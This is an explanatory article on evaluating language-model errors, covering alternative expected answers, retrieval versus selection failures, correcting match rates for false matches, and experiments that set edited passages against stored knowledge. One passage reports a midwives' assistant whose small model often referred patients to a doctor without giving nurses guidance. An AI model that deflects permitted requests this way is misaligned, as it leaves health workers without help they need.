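# Finding out why a language model answered wrongly by comparing its answer with alternative expected answers

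## Wrong answers and the mistakes that could have produced them

A language model can answer wrongly because it worked from the wrong information or because it reasoned badly from the right information. Comparing the wrong answer with alternative expected answers is one way to tell these apart. The evaluator starts with a question whose correct answer is known (the reference answer, also called the ground truth or gold answer) and works out what a model would answer if it made one specified mistake and did everything else correctly. That result is an alternative expected answer. If the model's wrong answer matches it, the specified mistake is a candidate explanation.

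The idea is older than language models. Brown and Burton proposed in 1978 that many of children's errors come from small edits to a correct procedure, and they used the edited procedures to predict further errors, according to *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of common mistakes in school mathematics. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and never borrows, will answer 35 to 52 − 27. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching assistants, includes an invented pupil who follows this rule. The rule reproduces all eight of the pupil's answers, including the two correct ones, which needed no borrowing. "Careless" is a poor diagnosis because it doesn't explain why the pupil got only those two right. "Has trouble with zeros" doesn't explain three of the wrong answers, which involve no zero.

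### How a model answers from documents

The question of whether a wrong answer came from wrong information or bad reasoning often comes up with systems that answer from a collection of documents. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as grounding a model's output in retrieved evidence rather than only in what the model learned in training.

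Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of a kind common in industry. Software first cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search component finds the passages most similar to it, and another model reorders them by relevance. The top few go into the prompt, which is the text the language model receives, and the language model writes an answer.

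*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without an internet connection. Its collection holds 87 clinical guideline documents, split into 63,650 passages, but the prompt for each question includes only three of them. The model then has to pick out what it needs from those three passages and reason from that to an answer.

In the common loop for newer systems, described by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, the model writes a query, looks over a ranked list of short snippets, opens some of the pages, and either answers or searches again. This adds another way to miss information, because the model may never open a page that appears in the results. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results list, and the two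 models they tested still often didn't open it.

Stored knowledge, which a model learned in training rather than from the prompt, can affect any step of this process. How much it helps depends on whether the answer was ever public. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) tested five models on 42 tasks about business software. Without supplied documents, the models scored about 23% on tasks whose answers exist only inside one customer's systems, and about 96% on tasks where the prompt already held everything needed. Adding retrieved passages raised the score on the private tasks by 64.3 points. The study comes from a company testing its own product on a single customer's data, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the grading.

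A model's stored knowledge can also cause wrong answers. *HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting medical information, defines over-reliance on stored knowledge as answering wrongly without any document and still answering wrongly when given a correct one. Leung and colleagues give an example from finance. A model was asked for a company's total liabilities, but the documents did not contain the answer. The model should have said so. Instead, it combined a few figures from the documents in a calculation it had invented and answered $85 million.

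### Retrieval, selection and reasoning failures

A retrieval failure occurs when the model doesn't receive the information it needs because a search component did not return it. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asks which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. Price got eight years and Torres four. The search found the passage about Price, but the step that reorders the results ranked it too low and dropped it, so the model answered "Torres". Leung and colleagues classify this as a reranking error, but the effect on the model is much the same as if the search had missed the passage, since Price's eight-year sentence was not in the prompt.

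In a selection failure, the model had the information it needed but used a different item. *MM-OPD* (2026), a study of how models read images, gives a clear example involving a line chart. The correct comparison was 22 + 25 > 39, which makes the answer "Yes". The model listed the values it needed, but then picked the wrong high and low points, correctly computed 22 + 28 < 55 and answered "No". *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, found similar errors in one system, which took a figure from the wrong row, period or indicator seven times. In most of those cases, its search had already returned the relevant table.

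A reasoning failure occurs when a model has the right information but draws the wrong conclusion. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which examines a multi-step search system, mentions comparison questions such as "who is younger?", where the model received the correct evidence but still made the wrong inference.

Real answers sometimes contain more than one kind of mistake. In an example from Leung and colleagues' collection, a model was asked which of two companies changed its board first. It replied that Green Fields did, in December 2021, ahead of JetWing in October 2021. JetWing actually changed its board in September, so the model had a wrong date and also treated December as earlier than October.

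The phrase "retrieving the wrong context" blurs the most important of these distinctions. It can mean that a search engine returned the wrong document, or that a model used the wrong item from a prompt that held the right one. Researchers use "retrieval" for both. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a retrieval failure means that the search returned no passage from the right source. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study "in-context retrieval", where the model itself has to find the relevant document among up to 10,000 in its prompt, without a separate search engine. *LongReasonArena* (2025) uses the term more broadly still. One of its tasks is to find two numbers in a long list that add up to a target. The models' equations were correct 98% of the time,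 and the paper concludes that the main source of failure is the model's "retrieval ability".

That last conclusion may well be right, but an engineer who saw only the word "retrieval" might try to tune a search index that does not exist. It is safer to use "retrieval failure" only when the search component did not return the needed information, and "selection failure" when the model had the information but did not select it.

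### Two sales reports

A small example shows how the comparison works. Report A lists 40 units sold at $30 each. Report B lists 25 units at $30. A user asks for report A's revenue after a 10% fee. Forty units at $30 come to $1,200, the fee takes $120, and the reference answer is 1,080. Two possible mistakes, using report B and leaving out the fee, give three wrong answers:

| Report used | Fee | Calculation | Answer |
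|---|---|---|---|
| A | deducted | 40 × 30 × 0.9 | 1,080 (reference answer) |
| B | deducted | 25 × 30 × 0.9 | 675 |
| A | left out | 40 × 30 | 1,200 |
| B | left out | 25 × 30 | 750 |

A model that answers 675 may have reasoned correctly from the wrong report. If it answers 1,200, it may have used the right report but reasoned incorrectly. To get 750, it would have to make both mistakes.

Any other number goes in the unmatched group, often labelled "other", but it may still come from an understandable mistake. A model that added the fee would answer 1,320, and one that pooled the two reports before deducting the fee would answer 1,755. These answers are unmatched only because nobody listed them as alternative expected answers.

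An answer of 675 suggests that the model used report B's unit count, but it doesn't show why. The search may have returned only report B, which would be a retrieval failure, or both reports may have been in the prompt and the model took the count from the wrong one, which would be a selection failure. The evaluator has to look at the prompt to find out which happened. The answer also doesn't show which report the price came from, since both list $30.

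If the numbers are poorly chosen, mistakes can also lead to the reference answer. If report B had listed 36 units, a model that used the wrong report and also left out the fee would have answered 36 × 30 = 1,080. That is the reference answer, so the evaluator would have marked it correct. Even with well-chosen numbers, how strongly a match points to a particular mistake depends on how often other mistakes lead to the same answer.

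Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, made this kind of comparison on real models. They placed a school mathematics problem among many others in a long prompt and checked whether each wrong answer equalled the correct answer to one of the other problems. For their first five models, 76% of wrong answers did when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The matches suggest that many of the models were solving one of the other problems, whereas a count of errors would have shown only that they did worse in the middle.

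### Why the cause matters

Pagadala and colleagues describe an employee who asks an internal assistant to check a refund rule that it previously got wrong. The assistant might find the policy and never open it, read the policy and repeat its earlier answer, or keep searching until it runs out of attempts. In each case the employee still lacks the right answer, but the people who run the system would have to look at a different component. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that fixing a search failure takes different people and tools from fixing a model failure.

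A better search component is the obvious fix, and sometimes it works very well. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested a model on questions about long past conversations. Replacing keyword search with a stronger combined method cut retrieval failures from 35.3% of all questions to 11.4%, and accuracy rose from 59.2% to 81.1%. Cases where the model had relevant material and still answered wrongly did not become less common (5.1% before, 6.2% after), but they were already rare.

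Ren made a similar upgrade to the midwives' assistant, but its answers barely changed. On a set of Kenyan clinical cases, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose from 0.270 to 0.396, while the share of expert-listed key facts in the answers went from 0.125 to 0.126. Without retrieval, the share of key facts was 0.178. Ren attributes the result to the small model that writes the answers, which often produced answers that referred the patient to a doctor and gave the nurse no guidance. Rewriting the prompt nearly eliminated this problem, but the answers were still best without retrieval. Pagadala and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the number of search results from five to 20. The searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. A modest benefit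 is still possible, but this evidence doesn't justify much expense.

So the same repair can raise the score by 22 points or not at all, depending on where the errors come from, and an accuracy score doesn't show their source. In the example of the two reports, the answers 675, 750 and 1,200 all score zero. If a system gets 60 out of 100 questions right, its score is the same whether the other 40 are all search failures or all forgotten fees.

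Systems with the same score can also differ in how they reach their correct answers. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, points out that two systems may both score 0.60 with documents when one would have scored 0.10 without them and the other 0.50, so the documents contribute very little to the second system's score. Averages over several abilities can hide differences too. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 62.1 and GPT-5 a score of 61.8. But Gemini led by 63.2 to 55.8 on questions answered from stored knowledge, and GPT-5 led by 77.7 to 63.9 on questions that called for web search.

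Researchers look for the causes of wrong answers in several ways. Some plant alternative answers by putting a false fact in the prompt or surrounding the right value with distractors, which are items that resemble the needed one but lead to a different answer. Others sort failures afterwards, using the documents the model received and its trace, which is the record of its searches, retrieved documents and written reasoning. Some test a suspected cause more directly by changing it and asking again, for instance after giving the model the right passage. Others insert a fault at a known step of a search and follow its effects through to the final answer. Researchers have also tried to measure, inside the model, which information it uses as it answers.

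## What a match does and does not show

Suppose an evaluator writes many questions like the one about the two sales reports, and a model gets 100 of them wrong. Sixty of the wrong answers match the alternative expected answer for using the wrong report. The share of failures caused by using the wrong report could be much lower than 60%, because other mistakes sometimes lead to the same number. It could also be higher, because the model may have used the wrong report and then made a second mistake that led to a different number.

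### From the match rate to the share of failures

Correcting for this takes two rates. The match sensitivity, s, is the share of failures with the suspected cause that produce the matching answer. The false match rate, f, is the share of failures with other causes that produce it anyway. If r is the share of all failures that have the suspected cause, the observed match rate M is the sum of the true matches and the false ones:

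M = rs + (1 − r)f

Solving for r gives

r = (M − f) / (s − f)

With M = 0.60 and s = 0.90, a false match rate of 0.20 gives r = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57. A false match rate of 0.50 gives r = 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. The same 60 matches could therefore mean that the wrong report caused more than half of the failures or only a quarter of them. Each match also becomes less trustworthy as the false match rate rises, because the share of matches that come from the wrong report falls from about 86% to about 38%.

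The formula comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and worked out how to correct it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies it to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for those rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false.

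That estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. An evaluator of language models can easily have the same problem. Suppose there are 200 wrong answers, M is 0.60, and s and f were each measured on 50 failures. If s is 0.90 and f is 0.20, the standard error of r is about 0.07. If f is 0.50 instead, the standard error is about 0.16, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

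When s and f are equal, the formula divides by zero and a match carries no information. The extreme case is a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer, so every failure matches whatever its cause.

The formula can also give an impossible result. If M is 0.10 and f is supposedly 0.20, r is negative. With a small sample this may be chance, but otherwise, as Edwards and colleagues explain, it suggests that the measured rates don't apply to the data at hand.

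### Measuring the two rates

To measure f, an evaluator can remove the suspected cause and see how often the matching answer still appears. In the sales example, this means leaving report B out of the prompt and counting how many of the wrong answers are still 675. To measure s, the evaluator can force the mistake, for instance by putting report B's figures under report A's title, and count how many of the resulting wrong answers are 675. Some researchers have measured sensitivity similarly, by injecting faults into searches.

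Both measurements assume that induced failures resemble natural ones, which may not be true. When a model picks the wrong report without being made to, the cause may be a long prompt, which would also make it more likely to leave out the fee. In that case, the induced failures would give too high an estimate of s. The alternative is to sample natural failures, establish their causes from other evidence and count the matches among them. This avoids the artificial setting but takes more work, and it still depends on identifying the causes correctly.

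The false match rate, f, is also an average over every other cause of failure, so it changes when the mix of causes changes. Forgetting the fee gives 1,200, not 675, so f will be low if forgotten fees make up most of the other failures. Once an engineer fixes the fee problem, the remaining causes may produce 675 more often. The old value of f would then be too low, even though the questions haven't changed.

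### Why unrelated failures give the same answer

Having few possible answers raises f. On a question with four options, a model that guesses among the three wrong ones will pick any particular one a third of the time. Open numerical answers make f much lower, but a long list of alternative expected answers can raise it again. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the 99 incorrect whole numbers from 1 to 100, one alternative would match about 1% of them by chance and 30 alternatives would match about 30%. This can affect any test that compares a wrong answer with the answers to all the other problems in a long prompt.

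Some wrong answers are much more common than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

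Some of the pairs were closely related, such as a text model and an image-reading model built on top of it, but this explains only part of the pattern. More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. On HELM, coming from the same company was associated with about two points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy was associated with more than five.

Agreement can be higher still in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

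Random guessing is therefore a poor baseline for f. Models may also prefer certain positions in a list of options, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) points out. That study compared shared errors with those expected if each model chose each wrong option just as often, but on different questions. It used only 46 difficult science questions, and one of its comparisons used only 12 that both models got wrong, so its results are tentative. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for some wrong answers being more attractive than others by measuring, for each question, how often the other models' wrong answers coincide.

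These agreement rates show that a particular wrong answer can be far more common than chance would suggest, even among models that share no search component or prompt. But none of the rates is a value of f. Two models may choose the same wrong option because they share the cause that the evaluator suspects, which would make the match a true one. The reference answer may also be wrong, which would make good models look as if they shared a mistake. An evaluator who gets a match on a popular wrong answer should find out how popular it is when the suspected cause is absent.

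### Two mistakes with one result

Different mistakes can also happen to produce the same answer. For example, the correct answer to 52 − 37 is 15. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 7 − 2 = 5 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens, and answers 25. Another pupil borrows correctly for the units, 12 − 7 = 5, but forgets to reduce the tens, and also answers 25. Changing the problem to 54 − 37 distinguishes the two mistakes, because the first pupil answers 23 and the second answers 27.

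The two rules give the same answer whenever the lower units digit is exactly five more than the upper one. This happens for five of the 45 pairs of units digits that require borrowing, including the pair in the earlier example, 52 − 27, where both rules give 35.

Education researchers were dealing with this problem in the 1970s. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) represented arithmetic as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in a column or borrowing from the next one. Each procedure could have faulty versions, which the report calls "bugs". A program switched on a bug and ran the whole network to work out what a pupil with that bug would answer. For 15,300 − 9,522 (the correct answer is 5,778), it produced more than 20 different wrong answers, including 14,222, which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from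 the larger in each column. Brown and VanLehn later reported that programs of this kind had analysed thousands of pupils' work.

One pupil in the 1977 report shows what a teacher could gain from this. Asked to add 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles in a word problem, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. He had set up the right sum, but whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit, which gives 3,191. He did the same throughout his written addition. In the terms used for language models, he had selected the right information and processed it wrongly. The teacher saw only the answer and wrongly assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

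The report also shows how a wrong diagnosis can match several answers. It describes a game called BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil with a hidden bug. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5, and then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They concluded that when a column came to ten or more, the pupil added the two digits of that total and wrote down the result, so 7 + 5 = 12 would become 1 + 2 = 3. This rule matches the pupil's answers to all three sums, which were 13, 15 and 23, but so does adding up every digit in the question. The team then tried 21 + 39, for which their rule gives 51, and the pupil answered 15. For 51 + 1,707, the pupil answered 21. Both answers are what the pupil would get by adding every digit.

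Brown and colleagues criticise the team for choosing test sums that were too similar to the original example. More sums of the same type would have produced more matches and more confidence in the wrong rule. For language models, the equivalent precaution is to list the rival causes first, then choose questions on which those causes would produce different answers. It isn't enough for a question to trigger the suspected mistake. *MalruleLib* builds its subtraction problems digit by digit so that the pupil has to borrow in the intended place, which ensures that a borrowing mistake can appear. But 52 − 37 also meets that requirement, and it can't distinguish between the two mistakes above.

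Several matches on well-chosen questions are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the evaluator gives the suspected cause a 25% chance, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.20. One match raises this to 60%, and three raise it to about 97%. This assumes that the same cause produced all three failures and that a rival cause would match on each question independently. If all three sums have units digits that differ by five, a pupil who forgets to reduce the tens will match every time, so the second and third matches add no further evidence.

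The assumption of a single cause can fail even for one pupil. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, an online summary of later work on the subject, quotes VanLehn's 1990 observation that pupils "shift back and forth among bugs". VanLehn attributes this to an incomplete procedure, which leaves the pupil stuck at the same point each time and improvising a different way out. A language model may well do something similar, particularly when its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The pattern over many questions can then show what usually goes wrong without establishing the cause of any particular error.

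### Why the right diagnosis can fail to match

A second mistake can hide the first. For example, a model that uses the wrong report and also forgets the fee will answer 750, not the 675 expected from using the wrong report alone. This happens more often when more steps follow the first mistake. If three steps follow and the model gets each right 90% of the time, only about 73% of its answers will match the expected one. Questions that need a lot of calculation are therefore a poor choice for finding out which source a model used.

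One remedy is to include combinations of mistakes among the alternatives. Brown and colleagues did this by running several bugs at once, and described a pupil who both carries wrongly and believes that 8 + 7 is 17. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and each added alternative is another number that an unrelated failure might produce. A loose comparison rule has a similar trade-off. If the evaluator accepts 680 as a match for 675, the test will detect models that round, but it will also count more coincidences as matches.

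Sometimes the alternative expected answer is itself wrong. This can happen when a language model works it out from a description of the mistake, which language models are not very good at. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) used 1,434 multiple-choice mathematics questions for which teachers had described the error behind each wrong option. Given the question and the description, the paper's best model produced the corresponding wrong option 51.6% of the time. For 130% of 40, the error "finds 13% of an amount" should lead to 5.2, but one of the weaker models in the comparison answered 12.

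That study used a small model, but a more capable one may correct the mistake. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a pupil's unfinished, flawed solution and told them to continue it without fixing anything. Even with worked examples to follow, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the pupil's wrong answer in 25.7% of cases and the correct answer in 70.7%. If the mistake is precise enough, it is safer to write it as a small program, as *MalruleLib* does, and use that to calculate the answer.

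A vague description of a mistake can't produce a useful alternative answer. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) had one model infer a misconception from a pupil's wrong answer and another simulate a pupil with that misconception, to check whether the simulated pupil gave the same answer. In their example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, but the pupil answers 17. The description "believes the range is the largest number" leads back to 17. The description "does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is true of almost anyone who gets the question wrong, and could lead to 2, 12 or many other numbers.

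### Do shared wrong answers have shared causes?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on competition mathematics. They collected 32 attempts at each problem, grouped the wrong ones by final answer, and asked a model judge whether pairs of attempts failed because of the same basic error. In 94% of the 127 problems with suitable groups, attempts with the same wrong answer shared an error more often than attempts with different wrong answers. Solutions were also worded more similarly when their answers agreed.

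This result supports treating a wrong answer as a clue to its cause, at least for repeated attempts at one problem. But 94% is the share of problems on which the comparison came out as expected, however small the difference, not the share of matching answers that had the same cause. The judge also read complete solutions, so it could see whether the final answers agreed, which may have influenced its verdict.

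The worked example is messier than the overall result. The problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. There are two such radii, 9 and 41, so the reference answer is 50. Nine of the 32 attempts answered 9 and four answered 41. Six answered 0, because they found one radius, also allowed its negative, and added the two. This gives 0 whether the radius found is 9 or 41, so the same answer can come from two different oversights. The attempts that answered 9 and 41 arguably made the same basic mistake. They assumed that only the shortest distance to the curve counts, but took different distances to be the shortest.

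Ikram and colleagues took wrong answers from a collection of tutoring dialogues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 12 explanations of how a seventh-grade pupil might have reached each one. After other models had removed implausible and duplicate explanations, 52.6% of the 1,848 remaining questions still had at least two explanations for the same wrong answer.

In one problem, a driver has 120 miles to cover in an hour and a half and spends the first half hour at 60 miles per hour. That leaves 90 miles to cover in an hour, so the correct answer is 90 miles per hour. A pupil could get the wrong answer of 60 by thinking that the driver had already covered 60 miles, or by dividing the remaining 90 miles by the full hour and a half. A tutor would need to explain each mistake differently.

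These routes are plausible inventions, and the study doesn't show how often real pupils take them. The figure of 52.6% may also be too high. For the driving problem, a third route that survived the filters calculates 90 correctly and then replaces it with 60 without justification. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge", and their filters were supposed to remove it. In a clearer case, a model that was supposed to explain why a pupil answered 4 instead of the correct 10 solved the problem correctly and then subtracted 6, a number that appears nowhere in the question. Of the 26,584 lines of reasoning that the model wrote, 23.8% received the lowest score for realism, which the judge reserved mainly for fudges and incoherent arithmetic.

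A model that is shown a wrong answer and asked what caused it can usually produce an explanation that leads to that answer, whether or not that explanation is correct. Working out the alternative expected answers before looking at the model's response prevents the explanation from being fitted to the response.

### What remains open

Even a match on a well-designed question leaves part of the cause unknown, since an answer of 675 doesn't show whether the search component or the model was at fault. Computer programming has the same limitation. Johnson, Draper and Soloway (1983) argued in *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business* that a faulty program alone isn't enough to identify a bug uniquely, because the diagnosis also depends on what the programmer intended.

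A failure to match doesn't rule out the suspected cause either. With r = 0.57, s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, about 14% of the unmatched answers still come from that cause. If second slips lower s to 0.50, an evaluator who assumed that none of the unmatched answers came from it would be wrong about 45% of them.

The unmatched answers also include mistakes that nobody thought of. Brown and colleagues mention a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. A program that represents the steps of addition but not copying down the problem will never find that bug. Unlisted causes can also produce matches, and a false match rate measured only on known causes will not include them.

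Repeated values in the remainder are worth examining. If 1,320 keeps appearing in the sales example, the model may be adding the fee. But an explanation devised to fit those answers will naturally fit them, as the BUGGY team's did. It needs to be tested on new questions for which it and other explanations predict different numbers.

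## Experiments that set stored knowledge against the supplied text or rule

A model given the right document can still answer from stored knowledge. This is hard to detect on ordinary questions, because the document and the stored knowledge usually lead to the same answer. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited the document so that the two answers differed.

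One of their questions was who the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the US declares war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so "Taiwan" became the reference answer and "Germany" became the alternative answer expected from a model that relied on its memory.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre and colleagues wrote software to make these edits for questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. In their main experiment, they replaced each answer with a random one of the same type from the same dataset. They gave the model the edited passage directly, so a search component could not be at fault. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and sorted its new answers into original, substitute and other.

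To summarise the results, they used a memorization ratio. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s is the share of substitutes, then

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A model that always followed the passage would score 0, and one that always gave the original answer would score 1.

The models were versions of T5, which is now several generations old. After training on Natural Questions, a collection of general questions, the model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. After training on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The memorization ratio also rose with model size. On questions that resembled the training data, it was under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) and at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

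The edits may have caused some of the failures. When the researchers read a sample of the edited passages and marked the answer themselves, they chose the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the expected answer in unedited passages.

### What the memorization ratio leaves out

The ratio excludes the "other" answers. Suppose one model gives 10 original answers, 40 substitutes and 50 others, while a second gives 20, 80 and 0. Both have a ratio of 20%, but half of the first model's answers match neither alternative.

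This happens with real systems too. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with a system that could read up to 100 passages at once, and edited the answer in all of them. One version, trained with 50 passages per question, had a ratio of 0.4% when it received one passage and 2.1% when it received 50. The share of "other" answers was about 18% with one passage and 49% with 50, even though the ratio alone would suggest that the system followed the text almost perfectly in both cases. The one-passage and 50-passage results come from somewhat different sets of questions, because the researchers again dropped any question that the system originally got wrong.

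Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "other" answers from each of their conditions. In the main condition, 19 of the 40 were made up and did not appear in the passage. For example, the model translated "El Pollo Loco", which means "the crazy chicken", as "the oiled bird". Seven were unrelated phrases from the passage, and five were different answers that were also correct. Another eight were original or substitute answers in a slightly different form, such as "Amsterdam" for the planted "New Amsterdam", and were counted as "other" only because the comparison rule required an exact match.

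This problem was worse in a condition that involved no conflict. The researchers replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and counted either name as correct. The model still gave "other" answers at least 15% of the time, but 40% of those in the hand-checked sample were the original answer in yet another form, so the strict comparison rule had made the model look less stable than it was.

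The researchers also tested a model that could only copy its answer from the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero, but at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. Changing one name can therefore cause errors even when a model cannot answer from memory, so an evaluator should not attribute every failure on an edited passage to stored knowledge.

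### Facts the model never knew

A low ratio is also ambiguous. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the model may never have known the original answer to some questions with a low ratio. Longpre and colleagues' filter does not exclude these questions, because a model that answers correctly when given the original passage may have copied the answer from it.

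Suppose a model can give the original answers to only 10 of 100 questions without the text. With the text, it gives the original answer to eight questions and the substitute to the other 92. Its ratio of 8% looks like a strong preference for the text, even though it gave the stored answer in eight of the 10 cases where it had one.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found this problem when testing 31 models, from GPT-2 to the more recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The prompts stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Prompts on other subjects included some about who wrote a given book. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave the real author, but they also could not name any of the authors when the prompt contained no falsehood.

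The same problem complicates the finding that larger models rely more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues also found this trend, but it was stronger for book authors (a rank correlation of 0.81 with model size) than for capitals (0.48). Most of the models could give the capitals from memory, but the smaller ones often could not give the authors. Part of the trend is therefore probably due to larger models storing more facts, rather than to a stronger tendency to use stored facts over the text. The results for T5 may have the same explanation.

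The simplest remedy is to ask each question without any document first and keep only those that the model gets right. Du and colleagues propose a different measure, called susceptibility, which does not require a remembered answer. If A is the model's answer to a question and C is the text that comes before it, then

susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer across all the texts tested, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the text is known. A model that answers the same way whatever text it is given has a susceptibility of zero. In one Pythia model, real people and places had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of 122 types of open question, as one would expect if the model had stored knowledge about the real ones. A high score shows that the answer changes with the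 text, but not that the model gives the answer in the text. An evaluator learns the latter when the model's answer matches the one in the text.

*MemoReason* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes the stored knowledge. It replaces familiar names in a document but keeps the question and the required reasoning the same. A change in accuracy suggests that familiarity with the names mattered, although the paper does not attribute the change to any particular mechanism inside the model.

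### Results on newer models

The newer models in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues have no stable preference for memory or text. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the Qwen3 models give the remembered answer less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average. It made the "Instruct" versions of Ministral-3 give that answer more often, by 20.9 points.

The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers differed by 95 points between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of…". A memorization ratio from a single prompt therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model. The models tested were fairly small open ones, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

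Supplied text can also mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for stored knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. These accuracies do not show how many of the wrong answers matched the contradictory text.

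The same paper reports that models in the 2021 experiment kept to stored knowledge 47% of the time. This seems to be a mix-up, because Chen and colleagues list 47% as the share of substitute answers and 17% as the share of original answers. The remaining 36% were "other".

### Did the model ignore the text or reject it?

A model that answers "Germany" after reading a passage about a US war with Taiwan may have ignored the passage. It may also have treated the passage as unreliable, which would be sensible, since the US did fight Germany. The answer is a mistake only if the user wants to know what is in the document rather than what happened.

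Longpre and colleagues have some evidence on this from a condition in which they used replacements of the wrong type. In one of these passages, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. If a model ignored the passage, the type of replacement would make no difference. In fact, when the correct answer was a name, the model accepted a different type of name more readily than a number or date. When the researchers replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. (The figure appears to be a memorization ratio, so it probably leaves out "other" answers.)

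The model's confidence also suggests that it did not ignore the passage completely. In the main experiment, when it gave the original answer both before and after the edit, it was more confident before the edit in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the question set. If the passage had not influenced the model, editing it would not have changed the model's confidence.

So the model probably did process the edited text in many of these cases, but it may not have judged the text to be false. If a question begins "how many" and the passage contains only a name where a number should be, the model may fall back on memory without assessing whether the passage is true. It may also have learned to discount passages in general. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with poorer search results relied more on memory, and that adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on familiar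 questions from about 30% to under 3%.

Some influences on newer models have little to do with whether the text is believable. Fouilhé and colleagues placed an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between a false statement, such as "London is the capital of Poland", and the question. For one Pythia model, 128 tokens of this text (a token is a word or part of a word) raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the same text often lowered that share.

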